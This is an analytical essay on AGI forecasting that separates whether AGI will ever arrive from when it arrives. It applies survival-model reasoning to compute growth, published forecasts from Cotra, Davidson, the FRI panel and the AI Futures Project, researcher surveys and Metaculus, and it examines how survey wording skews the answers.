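The feasibility doubter and the growth doubter both add 2 percentage points a year to the probability that AGI has arrived, so their forecasts are identical for the first 20 years. Anyone who saw only their ten-year forecasts would think they held the same view. After 20 years, the feasibility doubter's probability stays at 40%, while the growth doubter's keeps rising to 80%. Doubt about feasibility changes only incidence, whereas doubt about compute growth changes only latency, doubling every possible arrival time as in an accelerated failure time model.

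The clinic described earlier had to wait for more relapses to tell an unlikely relapse from a slow one. These two forecasters can learn something sooner because they expect compute to grow at different rates. Over five years, it would grow about 316-fold at the rate the feasibility doubter expects and about 18-fold at the rate the growth doubter expects.

If compute has grown 316-fold and AGI has not arrived, the growth doubter should adopt the baseline growth rate. Both doubters should also raise q slightly, the growth doubter from 0.20 to 0.25 and the feasibility doubter from 0.60 to 0.67. This is the same calculation that lowered the probability that an intact pump seal was flawed. The growth doubter now gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in each of the next fifteen years, and the feasibility doubter gives it 2.2%. The two now agree about growth because of the compute data, but they still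 disagree about feasibility almost as much as before.

The baseline forecaster spreads the probability of AGI evenly over ten factors of ten in compute, so if compute passes all ten without AGI, the forecaster has to conclude that AGI is impossible. A more careful forecaster would leave some probability for larger requirements.

### When slower growth means never

The growth doubter's p stays at 80% only because growth continues for 40 years. If compute stops growing after C factors of ten, the chance that AGI ever arrives is

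p = (1 − q) × C/10

For the ceiling doubter, C is 5 and p is 40%. Of the 60% chance that AGI never arrives, 20 points come from AGI being impossible and 40 from compute growth stopping before it reaches a level that would have been enough. The feasibility doubter also ends at 40%, but the ceiling doubter thinks AGI will come within ten years if it comes at all. Someone can therefore give AGI a lower probability than the baseline forecaster does and still expect it earlier if it arrives.

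The ceiling doubter and the baseline forecaster expect the same compute growth for the first ten years, so compute data from those years cannot distinguish between their views. Even when compute stops growing, the data won't show whether the stop is permanent, just as a quiet period in Putter and Andersen's simulations looked like a cure.

A delay can also lower the chance that an event ever happens if a competing event might come first, as scrapping could for the pumps with slower-failing seals. Suppose a catastrophe that would permanently end AI development has a constant rate of 0.05 a year. The baseline forecaster's chance of AGI ever arriving then falls from 80% to 51%, and the growth doubter's falls from 80% to 35%.

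Policy fits into the same scheme. The next table changes the baseline forecast in one or two ways at a time.

| Change to the baseline | AGI by year 20 | AGI ever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Five-year pause starting in year 5 | 60% | 80% |
| Permanent ban starting in year 5 | 20% | 20% |
| Catastrophe possible | 51% | 51% |
| Catastrophe possible, growth halved | 25% | 35% |

If nothing else can prevent AGI, a temporary pause in compute growth only delays it. If the catastrophe remains possible at the same rate throughout, the pause also lowers the chance that AGI ever arrives, from 51% to 43%. A permanent ban acts like a ceiling only if governments never repeal it and everyone obeys it. A forecaster who expects a ban to last twenty years has a doubt about timing.

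### The argument that learning AGI is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a mathematical argument that AGI is infeasible. By AGI they mean human-level AI that is general across domains, "able to incorporate arbitrary beliefs to solve arbitrary new problems". They grant that human thought is a form of computation, so they accept that such a machine is possible in principle. They deny that anyone can build one in practice by learning from data.

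They imagine an engineer who works under ideal conditions. The engineer can sample error-free examples of situations and of how people behave in them, and can use any learning method, present or future. The engineer only needs a modest probability of finding a program that chooses a human-like behavior somewhat more often than chance would.

The proof that this task is intractable assumes that a fast method for it exists and derives a contradiction. One could give the method either data that some short, efficient program predicts perfectly or data that no program of that length can predict better than chance. If the method produced a program that beat chance on fresh samples, the data would have to be of the first kind, so the method would quickly tell the two kinds apart. But Hirahara had already shown that telling them apart is intractable, so no such method can exist.

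van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system created in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They regard today's impressive systems as "decoys" that rigorous tests expose. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article, repeats the argument and says that AI systems cannot realistically scale to human cognition in the foreseeable future.

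In the threshold model, this argument puts the compute requirement far beyond the ten factors of ten, though still finite. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra bit of information in a situation doubles the work of learning. A hundred extra bits would then multiply the work by about 10³⁰, and compute growing by half a factor of ten a year would take 60 years to match that. A thousand extra bits would take 600 years. If compute could grow at this rate forever, even an exponentially growing requirement would only delay AGI. Compute can't grow that way indefinitely, because the supply of energy and materials is finite. Combined with this ceiling on compute, the theorem in effect raises a doubt about whether AGI will arrive.

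The theorem does not establish that human behavior is intractable to learn. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, points out that the proof requires the learning method to work on arbitrary data, whereas an engineer needs one that works on human behavior. Human behavior is highly structured. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. A method could learn human behavior by exploiting such structure and still fail on arbitrary data. If the method has to handle arbitrary data, the theorem shows only that some functions can't be learned, which computer scientists already knew.

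Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out too much. If we replace human behavior with the labels in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, the same steps would prove that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks do well.

This objection defeats the proof but doesn't show that AGI is feasible. Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. To repair the argument, someone would have to define human-like behavior precisely and account for the built-in tendencies that make a learning method better at some patterns than others. Until then, the theorem gives a forecaster little reason to raise or lower q.

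The two sides of this debate can also mean different things by AGI. A program that did every kind of mental work as well as people, but in ways no person would, could fail a test of human-like behavior and still be AGI under a definition based on performance. Van Rooij and colleagues also expect human-level performance to be out of reach, but their formal task measures resemblance to people.

### Impossible, or not by this method

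Some critics argue more narrowly that deep learning, the neural-network method behind current AI systems, is unlikely to produce AGI. Even if they are right, AGI may still arrive by another method.

A method doubter might divide the feasibility doubter's 60% into a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and a 40% chance that it needs a new method. They might also expect researchers to find the method after 30 years and build AGI with it immediately. The two doubters would then give the same probability of AGI by any date in the next 30 years, after which the method doubter's probability would jump from 40% to 80%. Compute data can't distinguish between their views, because both expect the same compute growth. A convincing account of what deep learning can't do, and of whether another method could do it, would be better evidence.

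A new method could also make AGI arrive sooner. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on an influential 2020 forecast, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one before then. The retrospective reports that no such shift had occurred by 2026, but that current methods had advanced faster than the forecast assumed. So even if deep learning can't produce AGI, concluding that AGI will arrive late, or has a high chance of never arriving, also requires a view about other methods.

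### How long compute can keep growing

Predictions about compute growth can be checked within a few years. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, warned that the growth of the 2010s could not last long and that a slowdown might already have begun, because training was expensive and AI chips were scarce. It compared a leading model from 2012 with one from 2020 that used 600,000 times as much compute, which implies growth of about 5.3-fold a year. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online analysis, puts the growth of the largest training systems at about 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026, including one planned for 2026. On these figures, CSET was right that growth would slow, but four years of 3.55-fold growth multiply compute by about 160.

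In Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Juniewicz and You (2026) find that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Leading AI companies are growing faster than the industry, and Epoch AI expects another year of roughly fourfold growth in the computing capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic. The two rates can't both continue for long, because the companies' share of all chips would keep rising. At these rates, a company that began with a tenth of the world's AI computing power would have all of it within five years.

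The length of training runs may also limit compute growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that the computing power used to train frontier models grows about 2.4-fold a year, close to the growth in the total stock of Nvidia chips. Total training compute has grown faster because companies have also trained their models for longer, but Epoch AI considers runs of more than a year unlikely under current conditions. If growth settled at 2.4-fold a year, the delay would be modest, with compute taking about 26 years instead of 20 to pass the ten factors of ten in the example.

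Electric power is a tighter constraint in the long run. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2025 and, according to Epoch AI, forecasts a "low double-digit" number for 2027. If its capacity reached 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 470 gigawatts four years later, roughly the average electricity consumption of the United States. More efficient chips can supply some compute growth without more power, but another twenty years of growth at the baseline rate is not assured.

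Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, concludes that compute growth can probably continue until 2030. It identifies a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of an earlier slowdown. Each could be temporary or lasting. If investors withdraw for five years and then return, AGI comes later, but if they conclude that larger systems will never be profitable and nobody else funds them, compute may stop growing before it reaches the threshold.

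One disappointing model is poor evidence of a lasting limit. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, and some observers took this as a sign that scaling was over. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives reasons to think the pause in scaling was temporary, including the time it takes to build data centers. Companies' total computing capacity has also kept growing, which is further evidence against a lasting limit.

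*Slowdown After 2028* forecasts slower compute growth. In the threshold model, the effect depends heavily on how much growth slows. Suppose compute grows at the baseline rate for two more years and then by 0.1 orders of magnitude (about 26%) a year. AGI still has an 80% chance of arriving eventually, but compute takes 92 years to pass the last possible threshold. If growth instead stops after two years, the chance is only 8%. If the catastrophe with a rate of 0.05 a year is possible, the chance under slow growth falls from 80% to 22%. In that case, a severe slowdown is mainly a reason to doubt whether AGI will arrive, even though growth never ends.

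In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers bases the skeptical case on the physical reality of computation. Physical limits on computing bear on whether AGI will happen, the question in the title, only if they stop progress before machines reach the required level. A reader who accepts the limits therefore still has to ask how far away that level is.

### A forecast with slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay particular AI capabilities. They use the "time horizon", a measure from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. It is how long people take to do the software tasks that AI agents can complete with a given reliability. The time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

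In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, A. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also use compute, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Slower compute growth therefore slows both training and algorithmic progress, and halving the rate of compute growth halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

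Whitfill and colleagues then apply OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens during the slowdown.

These are pure latency effects only because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate after the projections end in 2030. Under that assumption, the time horizon eventually passes every finite milestone.

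The size of the delays is less certain than their direction. Whitfill and colleagues tested one prediction of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but use nearly the same algorithms. As predicted, the time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, though it leveled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. They don't consider this evidence decisive. The model also assumes that experiments, not researchers, limit algorithmic progress. If AI systems doing research could speed up algorithmic progress without more compute, a compute slowdown would cause shorter delays.

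The same equation implies that a ceiling on compute would slow algorithmic progress without stopping it. With E constant, A keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. Suppose β is 1 and algorithms are becoming three times as efficient each year when compute stops growing. The next factor of ten in efficiency would then take about 8 years, the one after it about 80, and the third about 800. In theory this would only delay AGI, but in practice anyone who thought AGI required several more factors of ten in efficiency would have little reason to expect it at all.

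### How two early forecasts treated "never"

Two forecasts from the start of the decade used similar thresholds. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train it with 2020 algorithms by comparison with biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime. The largest of these quantities, all the computation in animal brains over evolutionary history, was almost twenty orders of magnitude more than anyone could reasonably afford in 2020.

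Cotra gave about a 10% chance that even this would not be enough. Cotra thought 25% seemed defensible but could not see how someone would defend 50% or more. For the final forecast, Cotra assumed that in these cases transformative AI would not arrive before 2100. The 10% is therefore a chance of "not this century" and includes cases where the requirements are very large but not impossible to meet. Cotra also allowed that a breakthrough in algorithms could make an apparently impossible task feasible.

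According to *Biological Anchors*, an earlier review of the report, the forecast reaches almost 80% by 2100. About half of the remaining 20% comes from the assumption just described, and the other half from cases in which one of the biological estimates is right but compute does not reach it by 2100, so the 20% is not the probability that AGI never arrives.

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* defines AGI as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. One of its models closely resembles the threshold model. It spreads 80% of the probability evenly over 20 factors of ten, up to the evolutionary estimate, and sets aside 20% for larger requirements. Each factor of ten therefore has a 4% chance of containing the threshold. As in Cotra's report, the 20% covers both very large requirements and impossible ones.

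Davidson's main models instead treat each year of research, or each increase in researchers or compute, as an attempt that might succeed. On their own, these models imply that AGI is certain to arrive eventually if these inputs keep growing, as in an ordinary survival model, where p equals 1. Davidson therefore added a separate probability that AGI is impossible, 10% in the central estimate and 20% in the most skeptical one, and raised it for each year without AGI.

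Each year without AGI raises the probability that it is impossible, but a long wait is strong evidence only for someone who expected AGI to come soon if it was possible. Suppose someone in 1956 gave a 20% chance that AGI was impossible and, if it was possible, a 1 in 300 chance of success in the first year. By 2020, their probability that AGI was impossible would have risen only to 23%. With a 1 in 10 chance in the first year, it would have risen to 67%. Davidson found such a large rise implausible and took it as a reason to reject high first-year chances.

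Even this separate figure mixes impossibility with delay. Davidson gave some weight to a model in which AGI requires so many independent advances that a century of effort has almost no chance of success, and allowed for it by raising the probability that AGI is impossible.

The largest known error in these forecasts concerns timing. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the assumptions in Cotra's report and Davidson's 2023 model with data from 2020 to 2025. The forecasts assumed that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, would grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew about 10.7-fold, because compute grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became three times as efficient each year. When John Crox put the observed rates into Davidson's model, the expected arrival of AGI moved 13 years earlier. Five years of data revealed the error in the growth rate, but they could not show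 whether Cotra's 10% probability that the requirements exceed every biological estimate was too high or too low.

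## What published AGI forecasts say about whether and when

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a forecasting panel's answers, from April and May 2026, to separate questions about whether AGI will arrive this century and when. The panel includes superforecasters, who have a strong record in earlier forecasting contests, and experts such as AI scientists, industry leaders and economists.

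For this survey, AGI is a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor. A footnote in the same post defines AGI differently, as a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

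The panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. They then gave the year they would expect this to happen, assuming it does. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

### What a conditional median leaves out

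The median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. With an 80% chance of that, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%. The heading above these results describes "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which a reader could easily mistake for an even chance. The next table combines the experts' conditional dates with several probabilities of arrival this century. Its last column interpolates between the published dates.

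| AGI this century | By 2039 | By 2050 | By 2065 | Overall chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15% | 30% | 45% | After 2065 |
| 80% (median answer) | 20% | 40% | 60% | About 2057 |
| 90% | 23% | 45% | 68% | About 2053 |
| 100% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 2050 |

The 40% is an approximation, because multiplying two medians doesn't give the median of the panelists' overall forecasts. For example, three panelists might give AGI a 95%, 80% and 40% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50%, 20% and 80% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%, but the panelists' overall chances are 48%, 16% and 32%, with a median of 32%. The actual panelists disagree a lot. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half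 to each expert's own uncertainty.

The remaining 20% covers AGI after 2100, AGI never arriving, and a panel that fails to agree that AGI exists, so the 80% is not the probability that AGI ever arrives. A forecaster who is certain that AGI will arrive eventually, and gives it a constant chance of about 2.2% a year, would also give an 80% chance of arrival before 2100. If AGI does arrive by then, the forecaster's 25%, 50% and 75% dates would be about 2037, 2050 and 2068, close to the experts' 2039, 2050 and 2065. So the published answers fit a zero chance that AGI never arrives almost as well as they fit a 20% chance.

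### A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a November post by six forecasters at the AI Futures Project, gives much earlier dates. Their main milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), reached roughly when an AI company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All six think SAR will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028.

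The dates from the panel's second question assume that AGI arrives this century, and multiplying by the probability of arrival removes that assumption. Lifland and colleagues instead assume no slowdown, much as the Kaplan–Meier curve for pump seals describes a factory that never scraps pumps. To get an overall forecast, a reader also needs the probability of a slowdown and a forecast for the case where one happens. Suppose someone gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 52%.

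Lifland and colleagues exclude a pause or substantial slowing of AI development from their forecast, but they consider it urgent and are trying to bring it about.

Lifland and colleagues' largest single piece of evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues translate these figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of such an acceleration by November was less than 4%.

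Most of their simple models extend a trend until it reaches the level required for SAR, which gives dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Such a trend eventually reaches any finite level, so these models can't yield a probability that SAR never arrives. Another of their models predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if AI can keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone. An overall forecast would also require the probability that this condition holds.

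Doubt about whether AGI will arrive explains very little of the gap between this forecast and the panel's, at least over the next few years. The experts' median answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If they had been certain that AGI would arrive this century and kept the same conditional dates, the figure would be 25%. That is still far below the forecast from Lifland and colleagues, who give a 35–65% chance before 2028 and therefore at least that by 2039. The definitions don't seem to explain the gap either, since TED-AI has to beat top experts and the panel's AGI only has to beat the 90th percentile, though the panel must also recognize it as AGI and its cost must be low enough.

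The two groups therefore disagree mainly about timing, although they may also differ about the chance of a slowdown, and the panel answered six months earlier. Some evidence suggests that the experts underestimated the pace of progress. Their median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, the best AI system would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. This is a reason to doubt the experts' dates, but a much weaker reason to doubt the 80% probability they gave.

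### The largest survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published October 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. An April 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, still relies on the survey for the dates researchers predict, but warns that no expert has a track record of predicting AGI.

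The survey contains two similar milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor is reached when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption.

| Milestone | Assumption | 10% chance | 50% chance |
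|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Science continues "without major negative disruption" | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor | None stated | 2037 | 2116 |

Half of the respondents gave the number of years until each milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Someone who gives HLMI an 80% chance of ever arriving has no number to give for 90%. Some people typed "never" or "infinity". Grace and colleagues entered these answers as 100 million years, and report that the 2023 results don't depend on the exact number. In the 2022 survey, they had used the latest year that any other respondent gave.

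The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, which for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. They could express doubt by giving low probabilities, but Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. A gamma curve always rises to 1, so each fitted forecast implies that the milestone will eventually arrive, and low probabilities only make it arrive later.

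Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 16% chance within 10 years, 29% within 20 and 50% within 40. The respondent may believe that HLMI will eventually come, or that it will never come if it hasn't come within 40 years. The survey's gamma curve passes through all three answers and continues to 75% after 80 years and 94% after 160. If the respondent believes HLMI will never come after 40 years, the curve wrongly replaces a 50% chance of "never" with a 50% chance that HLMI comes later.

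This matters little for the 2047 date, which falls within the period that respondents considered. It matters more for 2116, which is 93 years after the survey. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed dates considered full automation only up to 50 years ahead, so their probabilities for the next 43 years come from the fitted curves.

The gap of almost 70 years between the milestones is odd, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it. One possible cause is that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues undisrupted. Respondents who thought a catastrophe might permanently end AI research would give lower probabilities on the other question, which doesn't exclude that possibility.

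The possibility of a permanent disruption is unlikely to explain the gap on its own, because the early dates don't fit. The two HLMI dates fit a constant chance of about 3% a year. To move the 50% date from 24 years to 93, a permanent disruption would have to be about as likely as HLMI in any given year. But few disruptions would have happened by the 10% date, so that date would move by only a few months, and in the survey it moves by ten years. The dates for full automation look more like the HLMI dates stretched by a factor of nearly four, which is the pattern of a later event.

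### A date question that runs to 2199

The forecasting platform Metaculus has had a question open since 2020, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* To qualify, a single system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, score highly on exam questions from many fields, solve interview-style programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. In early December 2026, the estimate from about 1,900 forecasters was April 15, 2030.

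This question has no separate answer for "never". Metaculus explains that if an event hasn't happened by the end of an open-ended date range, the question resolves as later than that date. Here the range ends in December 2199, so AGI in 2250 and no AGI would count as the same outcome. A snapshot of the question from February 2025 shows 1.7% of the community forecast's probability beyond 2199, so the forecast probability of "never" was at most 1.7% at that time.

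That figure is weak evidence that forecasters have almost no doubt about whether AGI will arrive. The platform's community forecast is based on a median, so a minority who thought AGI would quite likely never arrive would barely move it. Forecasters also have little incentive to think hard about that possibility, since nobody can learn before 2199 whether they were right. The median date in the 2025 snapshot was April 4, 2030, so it moved only 11 days in 22 months without AGI.

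### Forecasters' reasons

Most of the reasons these forecasters give concern latency. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moves Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The date moved earlier because the forecasters had concluded that AI's capabilities were doubling faster and that the milestone required less than they had thought.

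Reasons for later dates often concern timing too. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress in 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They expected slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow progress further. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes a Forecasting Research Institute panelist's objection that radical change in major systems "just takes longer than 4-5 years". None of these reasons implies that AGI will never come, unless compute permanently stops growing before there is enough for AGI.

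Doubts about incidence are much rarer in these posts. The closest is in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which questions whether any finite value of METR's time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. If none does, the time horizon could keep growing forever without reaching the milestone. But the three forecasters treat this as a weakness of the measure, so they look for better ones, such as how much AI speeds up engineers' work, and still expect automated coders.

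Other factors could affect whether AGI arrives, when it arrives, or both. Forecasters on Metaculus mention a collapse in funding for AI companies, strict regulation in the United States and a war over Taiwan, each of which could have temporary or lasting effects. The platform's labels for such factors are "Hastens", "Delays" and "Increases Uncertainty". It has no label for a factor that a forecaster thinks would prevent AGI.

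The panelists' reasons are equally hard to sort into doubts about whether AGI will arrive and doubts about when. Murphy and colleagues analyzed 1.7 million words of panelists' explanations to find the reasons behind fast and slow forecasts, but either kind of doubt can lead to a slow forecast. In the 2026 survey, panelists also said what might enable or block AGI by 2040, but an obstacle that blocks AGI until 2040 may only delay it. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to ask each panelist whether removing the obstacle would change the chance that AGI ever arrives or only the date.

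### How wording changes the answers

The wording of a question can change a forecast by more than a decade. In Grace and colleagues' survey, the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 17 years away for respondents who gave dates for fixed probabilities and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities for fixed dates. The survey assigned respondents to the two versions at random, so the wording probably caused most of the difference. The same pattern appeared in 2016 and 2022.

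Part of the reason may be that asking for the year in which a probability reaches 50% suggests that it will reach 50%. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI will ever have experiences of its own, raises this possibility. Its respondents could not choose "never" when they gave dates for fixed probabilities, which may have made those dates too early. The survey avoided the problem elsewhere by asking for the probability that AI will never have subjective experience. Nobody seems to have tested how much a "never" option would change the dates people give for AGI.

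In an older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, conducted in 2012 and 2013, respondents could pick any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Assuming no major disruption to science, the median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance were 2022, 2040 and 2075. A "never" box gives only limited information about incidence. For example, someone who gives a year for 50% and ticks "never" for 90% must put the chance of eventual arrival between 50% and 90%.

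Wording can also change what a percentage refers to. In its first survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists what share of the panel would say that progress by 2030 had matched each of several scenarios. Reports then presented the average share for the rapid scenario, 23%, as its probability. But if every panelist were sure that exactly 23% would choose that scenario, the average would be 23% even though none of them expected a majority to choose it. After critics raised this objection, which *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* sets out, the institute revised the wording of its report and of *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel. The 2026 question avoids the mistake by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

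### Asking the two questions separately

A survey could separate the two questions with wording like this, after defining the milestone:

1. What is the probability that this will first happen before 2100, that it will first happen after 2100, and that it will never happen? The three answers must add up to 100%.
2. Suppose that it does happen at some time. By what year would you give it a 25%, a 50% and a 75% chance of having happened?
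3. Do your answers allow for wars, bans and deliberate slowdowns? If such an event happened, how would your answers to the first two questions change?

The first question gives p directly, as one minus the probability of "never". The second, unlike the panel's version, includes arrivals after 2100, so its answers describe latency. For the forecaster with a constant chance of 2.2% a year, the median would be about 2058 rather than 2050. The third question keeps readers from mistaking a forecast that excludes a slowdown for an overall forecast.

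The researcher could also ask some respondents directly for the chance of AGI by 2050 and compare it with the other respondents' chance that AGI ever arrives multiplied by their chance that it arrives by 2050 if it ever does. If the two results differ a lot, the wording is affecting the forecasts. The researcher should multiply each respondent's two answers before taking a median across the group.

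A serious drawback of "never" as a survey answer is that people who give it a high probability will lose points if AGI arrives, but can't be proved right by any date. A cutoff such as 2100 lets the organizers eventually score every answer, which is a good reason to keep the cutoff in the first question.
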